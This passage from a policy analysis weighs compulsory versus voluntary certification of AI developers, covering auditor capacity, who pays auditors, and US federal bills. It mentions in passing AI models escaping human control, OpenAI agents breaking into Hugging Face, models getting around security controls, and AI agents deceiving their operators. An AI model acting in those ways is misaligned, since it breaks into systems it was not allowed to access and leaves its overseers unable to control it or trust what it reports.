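| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 34 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 43 |
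| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

Only part of the gap between applications and certificates is backlog, because the applications include changes to existing certificates and requests that manufacturers withdrew or certifiers refused. One application can also lead to several certificates. In late 2022, applications exceeded certificates by 6,130, and certifiers had issued about 97 certificates a month since May 2021. At that pace, and assuming one certificate per application, clearing the difference would have taken more than five years, but certificates issued under the old rules were due to run out by May 2024.

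In March 2023 the EU therefore postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk, to prevent hospitals from losing devices they still needed. Manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 to qualify, and applications rose by 5,563 between February and June of that year, the largest increase between any two of the institute's surveys. Devices covered by the law could meanwhile stay on sale with their old certificates, although nobody had yet checked them against the new requirements.

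Certification is still slow. The institute asked certifiers how long they took, after signing a contract, to certify both a manufacturer's quality system and its product. About half said 13 to 18 months, and another 41% said longer. If Tern, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, needed such a certificate for its hospital triage tool, it might replace the underlying model several times before receiving one.

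More certifiers would not remove the whole delay, because some of it comes from incomplete applications. There are now 52 certifiers for medical devices, but only 14 said most of the applications they received were complete. Unready applicants also slowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme. The number of certifiers can also exaggerate capacity. Of the 41 in Team-NB's survey, 33 had each issued fewer than 300 certificates by the end of 2025, so the other eight must have issued at least 42% of the total.

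More than half of medical device companies in the EU reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules, according to a consultancy study cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. That figure doesn't show how many of the dropped products were unsafe and how many were merely unprofitable to certify.

### How many auditors would an AI mandate need?

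The answer depends on how many developers the mandate covers and how closely auditors look at each one. This estimate uses three levels of depth:

- **Short check:** a four-person team audits 15 companies a year, the maximum that Gujarat allows for factories. That gives the team about three weeks per company.
- **Compliance audit:** four people spend three months on each company. This is a guess at what it would take to read the documents, interview staff and assess internal controls, as Illinois requires.
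- **Embedded evaluators:** six people work inside the company all year, like METR's team at Anthropic.

The figures in the table are numbers of full-time auditors, based on audits being spread evenly over the year. They include an extra fifth so that other auditors can repeat some of the work, as in Gujarat.

| Depth | Ten developers | A thousand developers |
|---|---|---|
| Short check | 3 | 320 |
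| Compliance audit | 12 | 1,200 |
| Embedded evaluators | 72 | 7,200 |

A mandate for ten developers looks feasible even at the greatest depth. It would need 72 people with rare skills, many of whom could earn more at the companies they would examine, but money could probably solve that recruitment problem.

If a thousand developers needed certification, it would take years to have enough auditors for in-depth audits. Suppose 100 qualified auditors exist today and their number grows by 50% a year. Reaching 1,200 would take about six years, and 7,200 more than ten. Starting with 200 auditors would bring either target forward by less than two years. Short checks would be possible within about three years, but they would miss a lot. Two METR researchers spent three weeks testing just one monitoring system at OpenAI.

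Embedding evaluators at the ten most important developers and giving the other 990 a short check would take far fewer people, about 390 auditors. This works only if the regulator can tell which ten developers matter most, and a small company with an unexpectedly dangerous model would get only the short check.

If a thousand companies all needed a compliance audit in the same three months, the work would take 4,800 auditors, compared with 1,200 if the audits were spread over the year. A legislature could avoid that peak by giving companies different start dates.

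### Who chooses and pays the AI auditor?

California and Illinois both let companies choose their auditors, a choice that Gujarat removed. California's rules, as reproduced by GovBuddy, let designated auditors accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | California, voluntary | Illinois, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
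| Who chooses the auditor? | Factory | Random assignment | Company | Developer |
| Who pays? | Factory | Common fund | Company | Developer |
| Can the fee depend on a favourable result? | Yes, in practice | No | No | No |
| Does anyone routinely repeat the auditor's work? | No | Yes, a fifth of readings | Not required | Not required |

Both states ban fees that depend on the result, but auditors can still hope for repeat business, which probably encouraged leniency in Gujarat too. California's reference to market rates offers little protection if competition drives the price below the cost of an honest audit, as it did in Gujarat. Requiring a minimum number of hours or a fixed fee would be safer.

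The findings may not transfer fully to AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results apply to one setting, and they think auditors may care more about their reputations in a market with only a few firms. They add that even in very concentrated US markets, reporting has not stayed reliable without regulation. AI auditors will also have to use more judgment than the Gujarat auditors did. An engineer can measure chimney dust again, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its safety framework. Accuracy bonuses would work best for tests that a second auditor could repeat on the same version of a model.

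Random assignment would also need some changes. An AI auditor may take months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit complicated work. A state could, for example, assign an auditor for a non-renewable three-year term. Random assignment would achieve little if only two or three firms were qualified and one already worked for the developer.

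Illinois already has part of the mechanism for a common fund to pay auditors. According to Levi and colleagues, its emergency management agency can charge large developers a share of the cost of running the Act. If ten developers each paid $1 million, a state body could use the $10 million to hire the auditors. The legislature would have to change the law first, because the present fees cover only administration.

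Even if audit reports were honest, developers would still need to face consequences for bad ones. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat cut their pollution when they faced a regulator that could shut off their electricity. An Illinois developer with a bad report faces only fines that are tiny compared with its revenue. Changing who pays the auditor would make the report more believable, but the developer might still find it cheaper to admit to a problem than to fix it.

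## Should certification be compulsory for AI developers, and for which ones?

The main federal proposals of late 2026 would require only the developers of the most powerful AI models to accept outside checks. This narrows the dispute, because the usual objection about cost applies mainly to small companies. People still disagree about who should carry out the checks, whether a bad result should stop a release, and whether checks as unreliable as today's should be compulsory for anyone. The case for requiring the largest developers to be examined is stronger than the case for requiring a pass before every release.

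### Reasons to leave developers a choice

The best reason against compulsory certification is that AI audits are still immature, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A law that required a particular test could keep it in use after better ones existed. For example, a hypothetical test might catch 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If 10 of 100 models were dangerous, a regulator that blocked every flagged model would stop four dangerous models and nine safe ones, and would let six dangerous ones through.

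This is a strong objection to automatic blocking but a weaker one to compulsory examination, since a regulator could still use the 13 warnings to decide where to look harder. A mandate doesn't have to set the tests permanently either. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as drafted in July, an organisation that wanted a licence to assess developers would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The government would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete.

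Start-ups worry that compliance costs will protect the leading companies, a concern NTIA noted in 2024. The FRONTIER Act's supporters answer that the bill exempts start-ups. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin says it covers only a "handful of companies". A developer in the bill's audit tier must have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so an audit costing $3 million a year would add at most about 0.9% to that spending.

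Delay could hurt newcomers more than fees would. If a regulator took two months to approve a new model, a large developer could keep selling its previous one, while a start-up with a single product would earn nothing. The concern about protecting incumbents is therefore a stronger argument against licensing than against audits.

Supporters of voluntary schemes also say that companies can adapt faster than governments. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the White House and some congressional Republicans favour voluntary standards and self-regulation. Recent experience gives the argument about speed some support. Anthropic and OpenAI both arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies in the autumn of 2026, without a federal law requiring it. By contrast, most of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft,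 would take effect only after 18 months. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

Under a voluntary scheme, a company can give evaluators access quickly, but it can also withdraw that access quickly. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has moved towards compulsion. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, but by October she was proposing federal safety standards, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits.

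### Reasons to compel them

In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. Three days earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted the law to require them everywhere.

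The argument for compulsory certification matters most if the developer that stays out is the most dangerous one. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year, a fifth has a 4% chance, and a good audit halves the risk. The expected number of disasters is 0.08 without audits and 0.06 if only the four safer developers volunteer. A mandate that also covered the fifth would lower it to 0.04, so auditing one more company would double the reduction.

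That calculation assumes an audit works as well on a reluctant company as on a willing one, and this assumption is the weakest point in the case for compulsion. When the American chemical industry made outside certification a condition of membership, researchers found no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. The letter also relies heavily on incidents in which AI models escaped human control. These are evidence that companies' own safeguards failed, but not that an auditor would have noticed in time.

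A second reason for a mandate is that developers would no longer fear losing to a careless rival if everyone had to follow the same rule. But the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese developer that avoided the US market would apparently escape it. That gap is a weak reason to oppose a $3 million audit, which would hardly slow anyone down, but a better reason to be careful with a rule that could delay every new model by months.

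A compulsory audit also doesn't stop companies from rewriting their safety commitments. Like the Illinois law, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a developer loosen its safety framework if it published a justification within 30 days. But federal rules would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which Illinois lacks. For the very largest developers, a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

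Under the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could disagree widely about whether a model meets that test. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. An IVO that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would count $100 billion in expected harm and approve the safeguards, while one that put it at 3% would count $300 billion and reject them. By demanding government standards, the coalition is partly asking officials to settle such questions in public rather than leave them to whichever assessor the developer hires.

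### Why are OpenAI and Anthropic asking for rules?

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to regulate it and its competitors before adjourning. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists what the company wanted:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents;
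- compulsory monitoring for models that pursue the wrong goals;
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls;
- an evaluation of those goals that a model must pass before release.

Some of these would be uncomfortable for OpenAI. The notice rule would cover events like its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and a test before release could delay a profitable model. But as Stanciuc points out, the list suits a company with plenty of resources. One national rulebook would also be cheaper for OpenAI to follow than many state ones. The company originally opposed California's SB 53 and later pushed to make it tougher.

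A sincere company and a self-interested one could easily make the same request. They would probably differ more on provisions that require more of them than they already do, such as letting an outsider decide whether a model has passed or leaving stricter state laws in place.

Anthropic circulated a draft AI safety bill privately in Congress before Politico published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, though not for a particular result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's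 control. The bill would also override some state laws.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill put the company's business interests first and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This criticism is mostly fair. In June, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a power to block models that fell short in testing, which sounds broader than the draft's power, which was limited to imminent disasters. But the July FRONTIER Act, which Hashim considers much stronger, also limited emergency orders to imminent catastrophic risk and made them the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. The Act did list more dangers than the draft, and it covered development as well as release and use.

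Anthropic told reporters that its draft bill contained "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, four days after the leak and following an angry response from safety campaigners, the company said it would revise the bill.

### How the federal proposals differ

Three bills on the most advanced models were in circulation by early December. The table describes them, relying mainly on Hashim and colleagues, and adds a proposal that Senate leaders have been negotiating. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described that proposal in September, before any text was public.

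| Proposal | Status | Who must take part | Who tests | Can the government block a model? | Do stricter state laws survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July, since revised | Largest developers, in tiers | Licensed IVOs | Yes | Yes; the July version overrode them |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, introduced 3 December | Developers of advanced models | IVOs | Yes; release needs approval | Yes |
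| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, released 2 December | Frontier developers | Government staff inside companies | Yes | Yes |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | No text published by mid-September | Developers of the most advanced models | In dispute | Yes; companies could go to court | No |

#### Private or government testers?

Government evaluators would avoid the conflict of interest that Gujarat's experiment exposed. They might also be practical, because so few companies would need evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

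The value of government testing could still depend on how many models officials can test. The same analysis considers a proposal for compulsory federal testing in which the tester can't block a release and the developer may go ahead if the tester misses a deadline. If officials could test one model a month and developers finished three, the developers could legally release two of them untested.

An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested splitting the testing. Government experts would test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, since that requires national security knowledge, and outside groups would test whether AI agents deceive their operators. This seems sensible because it gives each test to the people most likely to be able to do it, but someone would have to take responsibility for the combined result.

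#### Who has to prove what?

All the proposals would let the government stop a model, but they treat doubt differently. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the July FRONTIER Act would have worked:

1. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary could restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem.
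3. A final order, lasting up to 90 days, would need a written finding, and renewing it would need a new one.
4. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court.

The penalties for ignoring an order would be a far more serious threat than Illinois's fines. A developer could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation could reach $900 million over 90 days, about 5% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. A wilful violation would also be a crime.

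Under this procedure, the government must prove that disaster is near before it can take a model off the market, so a model with ambiguous test results stays. Under the MONITOR Act, the same model can't be released until the developer gets approval. Licensing is therefore better at preventing disasters that nobody can yet prove are coming, but it causes more needless delay. With a test as weak as the hypothetical one, a regulator would often clear dangerous models and hold back safe ones.

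The SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards, give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities, which goes well beyond certification. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

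#### What would happen to the Illinois audit?

The July FRONTIER Act was partly meant to replace the Illinois, California and New York laws. Its annual audit was closely modeled on the Illinois one, including a provision letting developers restrict note-taking, but the penalties were much higher. A developer that skipped the federal audit for a year could owe $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Illinois would have lost the power to require more than Congress did, so the country could have been left without a strong audit if a later Congress weakened the federal one.

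None of the three bills currently overrides stricter state laws. The Senate talks may produce one that does, since Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state rules.

Any of these proposals could fail. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills, including one that would require outside audits, cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress starts in January will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE draft the only bipartisan proposal of the three, because Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version.

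### Compulsory at the top, voluntary below

A law could make certification compulsory for the largest developers and voluntary for others. The July FRONTIER Act had three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before. It counted revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but must publish a report on each model and report serious incidents |
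| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI | Annual audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI | Continuous assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

Spending is a better guide to danger than revenue alone, because a powerful model costs a lot to train whether or not anyone buys it. If Tern, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, spent $2 billion on AI in three years while earning $200 million, it would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one. But the federal bill also kept a revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory that spent the same $2 billion and sold nothing would escape both audits, even if it used a dangerous model for its own research.

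A second weakness is that officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Suppose the cost of building an equally capable model halved every year. A model that costs $10 billion to build today would cost $1.25 billion in three years and about $600 million in four. A developer could then match today's most powerful models without a compulsory audit, unless Congress changed the law. Officials should be able to move the thresholds in both directions.

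A legislature could instead sort developers by what their models can do. OpenAI asked for "capability-based" rules of this kind. Every frontier model would get a short compulsory test, and only those with dangerous abilities would need a full audit. Small developers with harmless models would save money, but those with unexpectedly dangerous ones would not be exempt because of their size. However, a poor screening test would leave certification voluntary for some dangerous models and give them an official result that made them look safe.

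Voluntary certification can be useful for developers below the threshold for compulsory audits, especially for products such as medical tools, whose buyers have their own reasons to want them checked. The voluntary certificate should have a different name from the compulsory audit, or buyers may assume that a company that paid for a brief review has undergone the full audit.

### A mandate that waits for a trigger

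Another compromise is to pass the mandate now but have it take effect only after a specified event. The July FRONTIER Act did this for its strictest check. Very large developers would have had a year to hire an IVO after the government first licensed one that could take on a client. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would have been due by the end of June. If the first such licence had followed six months later, the deadline would have been the end of 2028.

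This avoids ordering companies to hire assessors that don't exist. But one small IVO with room for one client would start the countdown to the duty for every very large developer, and if no IVO ever qualified, the duty would never begin. A fixed final date would deal with the second problem, perhaps with government staff doing the assessments until private assessors were ready.

Whether certification becomes compulsory could also depend on voluntary uptake. For example, a law might make audits compulsory in 2028 unless the audited developers accounted for at least 90% of the computing power used to train frontier models. If the law measured computing power instead of counting companies, the mandate would still take effect if one very large developer stayed out.

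Under the theory of regulatory threats, this should encourage companies to join. In the earlier example, Tern would accept a burden of up to $6 million to avoid a 30% chance of a $20 million mandate. If missing the target made the mandate certain, and Tern's decision determined whether the target was met, Tern would accept up to $20 million. But if developers shared a target, each might rely on the others to meet it. Applying the mandate only to developers that stayed out would solve this problem, but would leave developers little choice about being audited.

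Companies also have to believe that the mandate will take effect on schedule. They may doubt it because the Pentagon suspended its outside cybersecurity assessments and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI. If Tern thought there was an even chance of a similar retreat, it would count a $20 million mandate as only $10 million. A trigger should take effect without a further vote or official decision, so that a government would have to change the law publicly to back out.

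### What each side would have to show

Supporters of a voluntary system need to show that developers with the most dangerous models will join, and will stay when acting on the findings costs them money. If the signatories of the White House accord hire auditors by their December deadline, that will show only that they signed contracts. Much stronger evidence would be a signatory delaying a profitable release because of an auditor's finding and then keeping the auditor.

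Supporters of a mandate need evidence that an auditor can find serious problems at a company that doesn't want to be audited. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring with the company's cooperation, so that result doesn't show whether an auditor could do the same without it. The first Illinois reports may help, especially if they reveal problems that developers had not disclosed. Supporters of licensing would also have to show that tests are accurate enough to justify holding back a model when nobody can prove it is dangerous.
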